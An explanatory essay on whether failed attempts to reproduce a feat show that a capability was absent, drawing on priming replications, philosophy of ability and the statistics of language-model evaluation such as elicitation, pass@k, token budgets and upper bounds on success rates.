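# Whether failed attempts to reproduce a feat can show that a capability was absent

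## The question and its terms

When someone reports a remarkable feat and others fail to repeat it, people often take the failures as proof that nobody could have done it. Historians of science have argued this way about old experiments, and psychologists about laboratory effects. Since language models came into wide use, testers have made the same argument about them, reporting that a model lacks an ability because it failed a task.

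In this report, a feat is a claimed performance, and a reproduction attempt is any later try at it, by the same performer or another. A capability is what a performer can do under stated conditions, with stated resources, at a stated rate of success. A negative capability claim is a claim that a performer cannot do something, or could not at a given time. People usually accept a claim like "She can swim a mile" without these details, but the details matter once somebody denies it.

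### Three conclusions from one failure

Suppose a woman says that last August she swam across a lake three kilometres wide. The next summer, four friends try the same crossing and all turn back. They might conclude that she did not swim it, that she could not have swum it that August, or that nobody can swim it.

These claims are easy to confuse because the stronger ones imply the weaker ones. If nobody can cross the lake, then she could not have crossed it, and if she could not have crossed it even once, with luck, then she did not cross it. The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones, since she may have been able to cross the lake but never tried.

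Stronger claims need more evidence. A photograph of her at a wedding two hundred miles away would show that she did not swim, but not whether she could have. To show that she could not have done it, the friends need facts about her that August, for instance that she was recovering from a broken shoulder. To show that nobody can do it, they need evidence that applies to every swimmer, such as a current faster than anyone can swim, or a long run of failures by people much stronger than she is.

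The four failed swims are only indirect evidence about whether she crossed the lake last August. They make the crossing look harder than it did before, which makes her success less likely and so her report more doubtful. Any step in this inference can be weak. If the friends are poor swimmers, we learn almost nothing about the lake from their turning back, and so almost nothing about her.

In the 1990s, the psychologist John Bargh and his colleagues reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after handling words associated with old age. Doyen and colleagues later tried to reproduce the effect and could not. *Elderly Priming* (2026) pools the 15 tests, from 12 studies, that were in print by 2012 and calculates that a new test could have been expected to find an effect anywhere from −0.1, slightly in the wrong direction, to +1.0, which is very large. A failure was well within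 that range, so it did not contradict the earlier results, though it was a good reason to ask for stronger evidence. The case against the effect became strong only when large independent studies, with plans registered in advance, also failed to reproduce it. Even those studies do not show that Bargh's students walked at a normal pace that day, since they may well have been slow by chance.

Repeated failures are not necessarily stronger evidence that a capability was absent. *Replication of null results* points out that a small enough study will nearly always miss statistical significance (the usual threshold for treating a result as more than chance), so two studies that both find nothing may both have been too small to find anything.

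### How an attempt can differ from the original

A reproduction attempt never exactly repeats the original. It can differ in at least five ways, any of which might explain a failure.

- Another performer makes the attempt. The friends are not the woman, just as pilots who sit in a flight simulator to repeat what one crew did in a real emergency are not that crew.
- The equipment is different. She may have worn a wetsuit. Someone who rebuilds the balance with which Charles-Augustin de Coulomb reported measuring electrical repulsion in 1785 has a new instrument, however faithful the copy.
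- The performer has other knowledge or less practice. If she has swum in that lake since childhood, she knows where the current slackens, and she may not think to mention it.
- The resources are different: time, money, help, the number of tries. She had all day and a boat alongside. They had two hours before dark.
- The standard of success has changed. She counts a crossing with rests, floating on her back. Her friends do not.

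This list also helps anyone who wants to defend a feat that never happened, because some difference can always be found. Priming researchers explained failures this way for years. According to *Elderly Priming*, they paid attention to the direction of the effect and not its size, so a series of studies that had failed to reproduce Bargh's result appeared in print as discoveries of "moderators", conditions that strengthen or weaken an effect.

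*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have anything like a mind, offers a workable rule for telling an explanation from an excuse. One may infer from a failure that a capacity is missing only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with having the capacity. An alternative explanation must therefore account for the failure equally well, as well as being compatible with the capacity. Suppose someone reports swimming across a lake, and four friends try it and turn back. The friends may have worn different goggles, which is compatible with the lake being swimmable but is a poor explanation of why all four turned back. The best way to defend a reported feat is to restore the condition that differed and see whether the attempt then succeeds.

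A tester can often load the same language model, change one condition and run the test again a thousand times. This is seldom possible with a swimmer, because the tester can't go back to last August. Claims that an AI lacks a capability should therefore be easier to settle, although in practice there are a great many conditions to change.

### How a language model is tested

A language model is a program that continues text. It processes text in tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens can cause misleading failures. Models have often made mistakes about the letters in the word "strawberry", and *Deflating Deflationism* traces this to how the model receives the word, perhaps as "str", "aw" and "berry". Because the model has no direct access to the letters, the failure is more like poor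 eyesight than poor reasoning.

The tester supplies a prompt: the instructions, the question, and sometimes a few worked examples. In a process called sampling, software then draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Because the draw is random, the same model can answer the same prompt correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, but then repeating the prompt gives the tester no new information. A commenter in the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* notes that if the most likely continuation is wrong, the model will give that wrong answer every time, even where sampling many answers and ranking them would nearly always yield the right one.

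The number of attempts matters. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls each attempt at a task a trial and the logic that scores it a grader, and defines pass@k as the chance of at least one success in k trials. If a model solves a task in 2% of trials and the trials are independent, pass@k is 1 − 0.98^k, or about 18% for ten trials and 87% for a hundred. A tester who stops at ten will probably report that the model cannot do the task, even though a hundred trials would probably include a success.

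For anything longer than a question and an answer, the model needs a harness (many papers say "scaffold"), the software that gives it the task, keeps its notes and runs its tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes a command, the harness executes it and returns the output, and the loop continues until the model finishes or the harness stops it. A score therefore measures the model and harness together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, where it scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code.

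The harness does not always matter much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. For two of the models, accuracy barely changed; only one of six comparisons between harnesses showed a significant difference, and that was 1.7 percentage points. Token use did change. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. Under a tight token limit, that difference could easily have led to a difference in score.

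One such limit is the token budget, which is how much text a model may read and write while it works on a task. *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, reports that a task that takes a person a minute requires thousands of tokens, an hour's task millions, and a week's work billions, at least in software and computer security. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who had stopped at 10 million would have seen every model fail and could have wrongly concluded that the models were incapable of the attack.

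Testers can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples or rewards. If the model then succeeds, it can be unclear whether the tester uncovered an ability or installed one. Elicitation is the attempt to get the best performance a model can give, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test got from a model and the performance a better attempt could get.

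The last term to define is the standard of success. Graders make mistakes, and a strict grader can fail a good answer. In a guide, Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. Anthropic also advises in the guide that when a leading model fails a task in all of a hundred trials, the task is most likely broken. Most people would instead conclude that the model lacks the capability. The advice is based on experience with one kind of test, written quickly and in large numbers, so a carefully checked task with a known solution would deserve more trust.

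### The slogan of 2020 and the need to conclude

The dispute over what such failures mean took shape in the summer of 2020, when OpenAI gave a limited group of outsiders access to its model GPT-3. People widely shared the model's mistakes. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who had been testing the model on poetry and other tasks, thought many of them were the testers' fault. A heading in Branwen's *GPT 3* (2020), "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence", became the slogan for this view.

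Branwen argues that a model may fail because the prompt is badly written, the prompt contains too few examples, or the sampling settings are wrong. The question is whether any prompt works, and one failed prompt cannot settle that. Branwen compares the model to a child taking an intelligence test. A child is unlikely to score brilliantly by accident but can easily score badly on purpose, or out of fear or boredom, so a psychologist learns more from a high score than from a low one.

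Another early user made the same point by experiment. *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* reports asking the model for the opening of a story under an invented title, with four different lines above the title and five stories from each. The openings were noticeably better when the line called the piece "an award winning short story" than under the weakest of the four lines. In 4 of 24 tries the model produced something like a summary or a copyright notice instead of a story. The other twenty tries showed that GPT-3 could write stories, but someone who saw only those four might have concluded that it could not. The wording of a prompt mattered just as much in an exchange over whether GPT-3 could recognise nonsense questions, for which the computer scientist Ernest Davis ran his own trials.

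The slogan needs two qualifications. First, success proves knowledge only where luck is an unlikely explanation. A correct answer to a yes-or-no question proves very little, since enough coin flips will produce one. Second, sampling is not the only way to examine a model. Branwen also tried to teach GPT-3 parity, which means saying whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd or even number of ones, and looked at the probabilities behind the answers. They stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples the prompt contained. This is much more informative than a wrong answer, because a model that had half learned the task should have favoured the right digit at least slightly. It still does not rule out that another way of presenting the problem would work.

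"Any prompt" also covers more prompts than anyone could try, so on a strict reading no number of failures could justify a negative capability claim, even an obviously true one. People who must act on test results cannot use that standard. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes an effort to define capability thresholds, which are abilities that point to severe risk and should trigger protective measures when they appear. Such a threshold is useful only if testers can sometimes say that a model falls below it, which is a negative capability claim.

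Time and money also limit how thoroughly a model is tested. Under AISI's 2024 scheme, quick automated tests come first, and only a worrying or surprising result leads to slower manual work and then to several weeks with experts. A model that does badly in the quick tests may therefore never reach the thorough ones. AISI listed how often the quick tests miss something as an open question, and said that its methods needed much more work before it could claim to reach what a determined user might get out of a model. American guidance is no more advanced. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

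Raising the token budget does not by itself remove the difficulty because, as AISI noted in March 2026, beyond some point a tester pays for tokens that achieve nothing. AISI has more recently proposed raising the budget until further increases no longer help the model solve harder tasks, and treating that budget as the minimum for an informative test. This is a sensible rule for setting budgets, but a model with a bad prompt or a missing tool may also stop improving, and its graph of score against tokens would look just like that of a model that has reached its limit.

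## What it is to have a capability

Saying that a system "can" do something may mean several things, and a failed attempt may refute one of them but not another. Philosophers have tried for about a century to separate these meanings, mostly with examples of golfers, darts players and carefully packed glasses. Their distinctions apply to language models with little change.

### General and specific ability

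A concert pianist who has often performed a Chopin nocturne is waiting in an airport with no piano. Philosophers say that she has the general ability to play the nocturne, because she has learned it, but lacks the specific ability, because she has nothing to play it on. She would have both if she sat down at a tuned piano. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a performer has the specific ability when nothing stands between her and the act.

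If a pianist doesn't play a nocturne in an airport with no piano, we learn that she lacked the specific ability to play it there, but we learn nothing about her training. If she sits at a good piano, rested and willing, and breaks down on the first page night after night, we also have reason to doubt her general ability.

General abilities also differ in the range of conditions they cover. Perhaps she can play the nocturne only on her own piano, with the score open and nobody listening. This is still a general ability, because she keeps it while she is at the airport, but failing to play the nocturne in a concert hall would be weak evidence that she lacks it.

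Someone who reports a feat is claiming a specific ability, such as what a swimmer could do on a particular day in particular water. Claims about AI models are usually about general ability, since few people care whether a model could have solved a problem at one particular moment. A model that fails a task because the tester didn't give it a necessary tool may still have the general ability, just as a pianist in an airport without a piano still knows how to play.

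### Would she succeed if she tried?

The best-known philosophical account of ability is the conditional analysis, on which S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried. It gets most ordinary cases right. Most people would succeed if they tried to raise an arm and fail if they tried to jump over a house. The analysis has difficulty with three kinds of case.

In his 1956 lecture "Ifs and Cans", J. L. Austin described a golfer who misses a very short putt and is furious with himself because he could have holed it. The golfer did try, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried. Austin thought the golfer might still be right that he could have holed it in exactly those conditions, with the same green and wind.

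Defenders of the analysis can reply that it covers only specific ability, so the golfer lacked the specific ability at that moment but kept the general one. This is consistent, but it is odd to say that he wasn't in a position to hole the putt when nothing prevented him. The philosopher Romy Jaster offers a better repair. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, someone has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. A golfer who holes 95 such putts in 100 has the ability even on the day he misses.

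Anthony Kenny describes a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in his life. He tried and he hit it, so the conditional "if he tried, he would hit it" seems true of him, yet nobody would say that he is able to hit bull's-eyes. Kenny concluded that being able to do something requires more than the possibility of doing it, since whatever actually happens is possible.

The philosopher Alfred Mele allows that, in a thin sense, people are able to do whatever they in fact do. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it. Mele calls this simple ability, and reserves intentional ability for cases where the performer has some control. The difference matters for disputed feats. If a freak calm helped a swimmer cross a lake, her report that she crossed it is true, and her own failures the next summer don't contradict it.

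In the remaining kind of case, something interferes whenever the performer tries. Philosophers call this interference a mask, and their usual example is a glass packed in styrofoam, which is still fragile although it would not break if struck. Similarly, if the pianist's hands cramp whenever she sits down in front of an audience, she would fail to play the nocturne there even though she has not forgotten it.

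Philosophers disagree about whether she can play. The "new dispositionalists", among them Michael Fara, treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, and dispositions persist when masked, as the glass example shows. Randolph Clarke objects that in an ordinary sense she can't play if something would stop her and she has no control over whether it is present. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that the newer view has some of the same problems as the conditional analysis.

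A tester doesn't have to settle whether a pianist who gets a cramp at every concert counts as capable, but does have to find out about the cramp. Repeating the test won't reveal it. Repeated attempts will soon show that a golfer can putt, because one of the putts will go in. The pianist will fail every time because of the cramp, so a tester who has seen ten failures will learn almost nothing from seeing a hundred.

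A single failure or success does not settle whether a performer has a capability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states the same rule for language models. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation, not yet a diagnosis. The number of failures needed to show that a capability is absent depends on rates and sample sizes.

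### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished what speakers know of their language (competence) from what they say and understand on a particular occasion (performance). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives examples. Native speakers of English sometimes say "swimmed" or lose track of sentences that nest one clause inside another inside a third. They know the rules of English, but their memory or attention has failed. When the same people fail to understand Mandarin, it is because they don't know the language.

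Psychologists have used the distinction to design better tests. Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to care what will happen, perhaps because they don't know that unsupported objects fall, or perhaps just because they have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, and the infants stared longer at the floating ones. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along. The longer stares are only weak evidence that infants know that much, but they are enough to show that we can't safely infer ignorance from dropped toys.

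The psychologist Firestone argues for the same care in comparing people and machines. Image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture, sometimes label a pattern of visual noise "crossword puzzle" with great confidence. Critics had taken such errors as a sign that the programs see nothing as people do. But a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it can't answer "grey bars on a swirling background", as a person would. Zhou and Firestone put people under the same restriction, offering them "crossword puzzle" alongside other labels from the list. People chose the machine's label more often than chance would predict, a modest result that still makes the errors much less strange.

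In another of Firestone's cases, the test material favoured one side. People can recognise an object from a small crop of a photograph, but below a critical size their accuracy collapses. Neural networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same crops, and the researchers inferred that human and machine recognition differ in kind. But they had selected the crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected crops by testing the networks instead, the networks' accuracy collapsed just as sharply. People and networks still relied on different parts of the picture, but the difference was smaller than the original researchers had claimed.

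### What "trying" can mean for a model

We can apply the conditional analysis to a language model without settling whether it has a will, but we need to translate "would succeed if it tried" into terms that apply to models. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose a translation.

Engineers seem to assume that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions, which include the prompt, the sampling settings and any tools. On this assumption, failing because of a bad prompt doesn't show that a model lacks a capability, but successes that have nothing to do with the task still count. Suppose a user instructs a model to reply "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the correct answer without doing any addition.

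The same thing happens by accident in real tests. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues examined BERT, an early language model that scored well on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They traced much of its success to shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, BERT's score fell.

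Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, the outputs best explained as attempts at the task reliably succeed across many questions. They call producing such an output "trying" for convenience, and claim nothing about what goes on inside the model.

A tester can check whether an output was an attempt at the task by changing the question. The answer should change if the edit matters to the task and stay the same otherwise. If 23 becomes 24 in an addition problem, a model that is adding will give a new total, but it will give the original total if the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to reply "57" fails the first check, and a model that picks random numbers between 50 and 60 fails the second.

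A wrong answer can pass both checks. A model that never carried a digit would give 51 for 27 + 34, however the tester worded the question, and 52 for 28 + 34. These answers would be failed attempts to add, and they would count as evidence that the model can't add.

The full procedure is to write many questions, put them to the model under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail a pre-chosen test of whether the model was trying, and score the rest. The model has the capability if and only if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions.

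Changes to a test can matter a great deal because they affect whether a model attempts the task or whether its attempts succeed. Putting worked examples in a prompt makes the model more likely to attempt the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, partly so that they refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries and leaves the capability in place. A content filter that blocked every harmful output would mask the capability, as styrofoam packing masks the fragility of a glass. The model and filter together could not produce the harmful text, though the model alone could.

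The filter example also shows that a tester has to specify what the performer is. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the mathematical function that assigns scores to possible next tokens, and count everything else as background. They admit that this is largely a convention. On their view, fine-tuning produces a new model, so the new model's success is not strictly a success of the old one. But if very little extra training was enough, they take that as indirect evidence that the old model already had the capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws a stricter line, calling a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. A tester who finds that fine-tuning on a hundred examples turns failure into success could therefore conclude that the original model had the capability or that it lacked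 it, depending on the definition.

The account has weaknesses, some of which Harding and Sharadin concede. Training could be so thorough that a model would never attempt hate speech under any prompt. The conditional might still be true of the model, since it would succeed if it tried, but most people would say the training had removed the ability. Philosophers know this problem from Keith Lehrer's example of a man with such a horror of red sweets that he can't choose to take one, though he would take one if he chose to. Harding and Sharadin suggest that their account could also require a suitable action to be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a real probability of producing it.

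A more practical difficulty is that a model with no grasp of a task may give a different answer each time someone rewords the question. By the two checks it isn't trying, so the tester discards its failures, even though most people would consider them the plainest sign that it can't do the task. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, but they don't specify how wide the range must be.

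### Obstacles that look like incompetence

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, think that researchers are much more willing to doubt a model's successes than its failures. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Auxiliary factors, which are things outside the competence, can also affect the result. They call it "auxiliary oversight" to overlook these factors and assume that failure always shows a lack of competence.

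One such factor is an unnecessary demand in the test. Hu and Frank compared two ways of finding out whether a model is sensitive to grammar. One was to show it a pair such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which was better English. The other was to check which sentence the model assigned the higher probability. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. Judging sentences on request is a further skill, and a model can lack it while still tracking grammar. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary if it makes performance worse and is conceptually independent of the competence in question.

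Too little computation can have the same effect. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can pass its internal state through the same layers as many times as the user allows before it answers. In one test, somebody putting glow sticks into jars had to buy larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what that was. It favoured "jars" after a few passes but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", when given more passes and no other change.

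The remaining factor is interference inside the model. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Partway through training, the network contained a general method for these sums but still did badly on new ones because memorised answers interfered. Further training removed those answers, and its score on new sums rose. This is the most direct evidence of the three, since the researchers found the method itself, but it comes from a network trained on a single kind of sum.

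Comparisons with people can also mislead, because people and models may face different obstacles. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs in deeply nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had faced.

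### Whether any failure can be explained away

All this makes a negative result easy to dismiss. As with a disputed feat, someone can always offer another excuse for the failure, and nobody can observe competence directly. Millière and Rathkopf's phrase "ideal conditions" adds to the problem because it doesn't limit how ideal the conditions may be. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any correct answer, so with unlimited tries it would eventually pass any test.

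*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions whether it is fair for linguists to hold errors against models when they excuse the same errors in people as slips of performance. It may be right to excuse both. Alternatively, people may know grammar less perfectly than linguists assume, in which case their errors should count too, provided the test conditions match. Equal treatment is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection that an excuse is inadequate if it can't be checked, whether it is applied to people or models.

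A stronger reply is to remove the supposed obstacle and see whether the performer then succeeds, as one would check a disputed feat. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, and one explanation is that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers tested this by raising a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and teaching him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone says that we may "feel safer" in concluding that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. That caution seems about right, since the evidence comes from one animal and one method of teaching.

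Firestone's example from machine vision is weaker evidence that a capability is absent. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to classify two shapes as the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. They had ruled out visual sharpness as the cause, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. Firestone took the failure to reflect a deep difference between people and networks. The obvious excuses for the failure don't apply, but Kim and colleagues inferred a "fundamental inability" in a whole class of networks, and a single network of that class that learned the task would refute this.

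*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) makes removing obstacles a routine measurement for models that process images as well as text. It compares a model's success rate on a task when the model works unaided, when it receives correct answers to the preliminary steps, and when it receives wrong ones. Suppose a model fails to say how much sales rose between two years on a chart, and the tester then gives it the two sales figures. If it now answers correctly, the trouble was in reading the chart. If it still fails, chart-reading isn't the whole explanation, though the model may be failing at another preliminary step that nobody listed.

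Millière and Rathkopf propose looking inside the model for the mechanism, as Nanda and colleagues did. They acknowledge that this can also mislead, because researchers sometimes find a mechanism that contributes little to what the model does. Harding and Sharadin require testers to decide in advance how they will judge whether the model tried. Otherwise a defender could dismiss every failure as a non-attempt and report a perfect score.

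These replies deal with particular excuses. The objection is correct that they can't show that no obstacle remains. But a tester doesn't have to claim that a performer would fail under every imaginable condition, and can instead state which conditions the claim covers.

### The form of a testable claim

Some technical definitions already cover part of what a definition of capability needs. In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, a model has a capability when its average score, over a stated range of questions and prompts, stays clearly above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for the probability that a model solves a problem within a computing budget. Below the first, which is tiny, the problem is effectively out of reach. Above the second, which is much higher, the model solves the problem reliably, which excludes lucky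 guesses. People are likely to argue about problems in between, because each side can point to runs that support its view.

A claim that a test could refute should state the performer, the task, the conditions, the resources, the rate of success and the time. The table uses invented details to show one way to make the vague claim "That chatbot can't multiply big numbers" testable.

| Part | What the speaker might mean |
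|---|---|
| Performer | The March version of the model, without a calculator or any other tool |
| Task | Giving the exact product of two random six-digit numbers |
| Conditions | The best of five prompts, which the tester selects beforehand using other numbers |
| Resources | One attempt at each product, and at most 4,000 tokens |
| Rate of success | Below 10% |
| Time | The first week of April |

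Anyone who doubts the claim that the model lacks this capability can run the test. If the model gets 300 products right out of 1,000, the claim is false, whatever hidden weaknesses the model may have. If it gets 12 right, giving it a calculator wouldn't refute the claim, because a model with a calculator is a different performer. The time of the test matters because a developer may change a model without changing its name.

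A claim this precise covers very little. It doesn't cover what the model would do with a sixth prompt, or with 40,000 tokens. How much a claim needs to cover depends on its use. Harding and Sharadin advise holding fixed whatever is fixed where people will use the model, and varying whatever its users can vary. For a chatbot on a website, that is mostly the prompt, so a company that wants to know whether its customers could get correct products out of the model would need to test many more prompts than five.

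## How strongly a failure counts as evidence

Branwen's slogan about GPT-3 applies to any test. One genuine success shows that a performer can do something, but no finite number of failures shows that the performer can't. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average. A tester who runs it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing only failures, which is also what the tester would see from a model that could never solve the problem.

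*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities among the basic limits of testing. Testing can't prove such a bound, but people often act on evidence that falls short of proof. Someone who can't find her keys in a shallow drawer has good reason to look elsewhere, because she would probably have seen them if they were there. A glance into a cluttered garage would have given her almost no reason to rule it out, because she could easily have missed them.

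### What one failure does to the odds

A test's sensitivity is the probability that it produces a success when the capability is present. If 500 of 1,000 models have a capability and the test's sensitivity is 95%, 475 of the capable models succeed and 25 fail. If the other 500 models all fail, there are 525 failures, 25 of them from capable models. A failure therefore lowers the probability that a model is capable from 50% to about 5%.

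If the sensitivity is only 20%, 400 of the capable models fail too. The tester's model is then one of 900 that fail, 400 of which are capable, so the probability that it is capable has fallen only to about 44%.

In general, if π is the probability before the test that the performer is capable, and s is the sensitivity, then

P(capable | failure) = (1 − s)π / [(1 − s)π + (1 − π)]

The numerator counts the capable performers who fail, and the denominator counts everyone who fails. Equivalently, a failure multiplies the odds that the performer is capable by 1 − s.

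How probable the capability seemed before the test matters as much as the test itself. Someone who was 90% sure that a model had the capability, and then saw it fail the more sensitive test, should still think there is a 31% chance that the model has it. Two people who see the same failure and agree on how good the test is can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the model has the capability, because they started with different probabilities.

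The formula changes a little if incapable performers sometimes succeed by luck. The strength of the evidence then depends on how much more often incapable performers fail than capable ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. If an attack has a 90% chance of working on both unsafe and safe models, its failure is no evidence of which kind is being tested. If it has a 90% chance on an unsafe model and a 10% chance on a safe one, a single failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine.

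This seems to contradict the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the saying using the Law of Likelihood, the rule that an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. One of his examples is the search for fossils intermediate in form between two living species. If finding such a fossil is evidence that the species share an ancestor, then searching and not finding one must be evidence that they don't, because whatever makes finding one more probable makes not finding one less probable.

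A failed search may be very weak evidence, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search has a 2% chance of turning up an intermediate fossil if the species share an ancestor and a 1% chance if they don't. Finding one would double the odds of common ancestry, whereas finding none would lower them by about 1%. So the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false as logic, but it is good advice when a search would probably have found nothing either way.

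A defender of the saying could reply that scientists distinguish a reason to believe something from objective evidence for it, and that objective evidence requires objective probabilities. Nobody knows the chance of finding a particular kind of fossil to within a factor of two, and the sensitivity of a test is often just as uncertain. A tester who guesses that it is 95% can put that number into the formula, but somebody who guesses 20% has no reason to accept the answer.

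### Repeated failures

If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another, n failures multiply the odds that the performer is capable by (1 − s)^n, where s is the test's sensitivity. Fourteen independent failures on a test with 20% sensitivity are therefore slightly stronger evidence against the capability than one failure on a test with 95% sensitivity.

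Ecologists do this calculation to decide whether an animal has gone from a site. *Using areas of known occupancy to identify sources of variation in detection* estimates that one visit to an occupied breeding territory has a 20.7% chance of finding a white-headed vulture. A surveyor therefore needs about 13 visits to an occupied territory to have a 95% chance of seeing a bird. The paper gives a range of 9 to 20 visits because the detection rate is itself an estimate.

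Whether thirteen empty visits make it 95% likely that the birds have gone depends on how likely they were to be there beforehand. *Optimizing occupancy surveys by maximizing detection probability*, a study of amphibians in ponds, uses a formula that includes how common the species is in the area. It is the formula for P(capable | failure), extended to repeated visits and rearranged to give the number of visits needed. At the vulture's detection rate, bringing the probability that birds are present below 5% takes 4 empty visits if it started at 10%, 13 if it started at 50%, and 23 if it started at 90%.

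Improving a test often takes less effort than repeating it. Surveyors look for snakes by putting out artificial covers for them to hide under. *Optimising monitoring efforts for secretive snakes* reports that a visit to a site with 95 covers had a 33% chance of detecting snakes, compared with 19% for a site with the 10 covers used in an existing survey scheme. Surveyors needed 7 visits with 95 covers, or 15 with 10, to be 95% confident that snakes were absent. At six of the study's 19 sites, they had found no snakes but had not made enough visits to conclude that snakes were absent.

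### Putting a limit on the success rate

A language model's output is partly random, so it is usually more useful to ask how often the model succeeds than whether it ever could. A run of failures can show that the success rate is probably low, but not that it is zero.

If a model succeeds in a proportion p of attempts, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. When p is large, a long run of failures is very unlikely. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening, and treat any higher value as ruled out. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

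p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten failures give an upper limit of about 26%, and 60 failures give 4.9%. To get below 0.1%, a tester needs 2,995 failures in a row.

Surgeons use a shortcut for the same calculation. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is more than 30, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises doctors to take 3/n as the highest plausible rate. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without the complication should therefore tell a patient that the risk could be as high as 5%.

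The 26% limit is far above a best guess. After ten failures, someone who had thought every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would give the next attempt a 1 in 12 chance of success. Another standard way of representing ignorance gives 1 in 22. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit to be cautious can backfire when the number goes into further calculations, and recommends stating prior beliefs openly. This is good advice when people have relevant knowledge, but it also lets a developer who is confident that a model is safe build that confidence into the result.

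A model that rarely succeeds on a single attempt may still succeed for users who can try many times. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (pass@100) is 63%. If we know only that a tester failed 60 times, the rate could be as high as 4.9%, at which a user with 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

We can also work backwards from the number of attempts a user makes. To conclude that somebody with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, the tester must fail about 5,840 times in a row. Whatever number of attempts the user makes, the tester must make about 58 times as many. Few testers can do that for a task that takes hours, but the calculation still shows how strong their evidence is.

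When the question is how often something happens, a run with no successes can be stronger evidence than a single success. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and that it does so for 0.5%. If 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench test set, produce no harmful answers, the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower fall about fourteenfold. A single harmful answer would prove that the model can give one, but it would still favour the lower rate, because we would expect about five at the higher rate.

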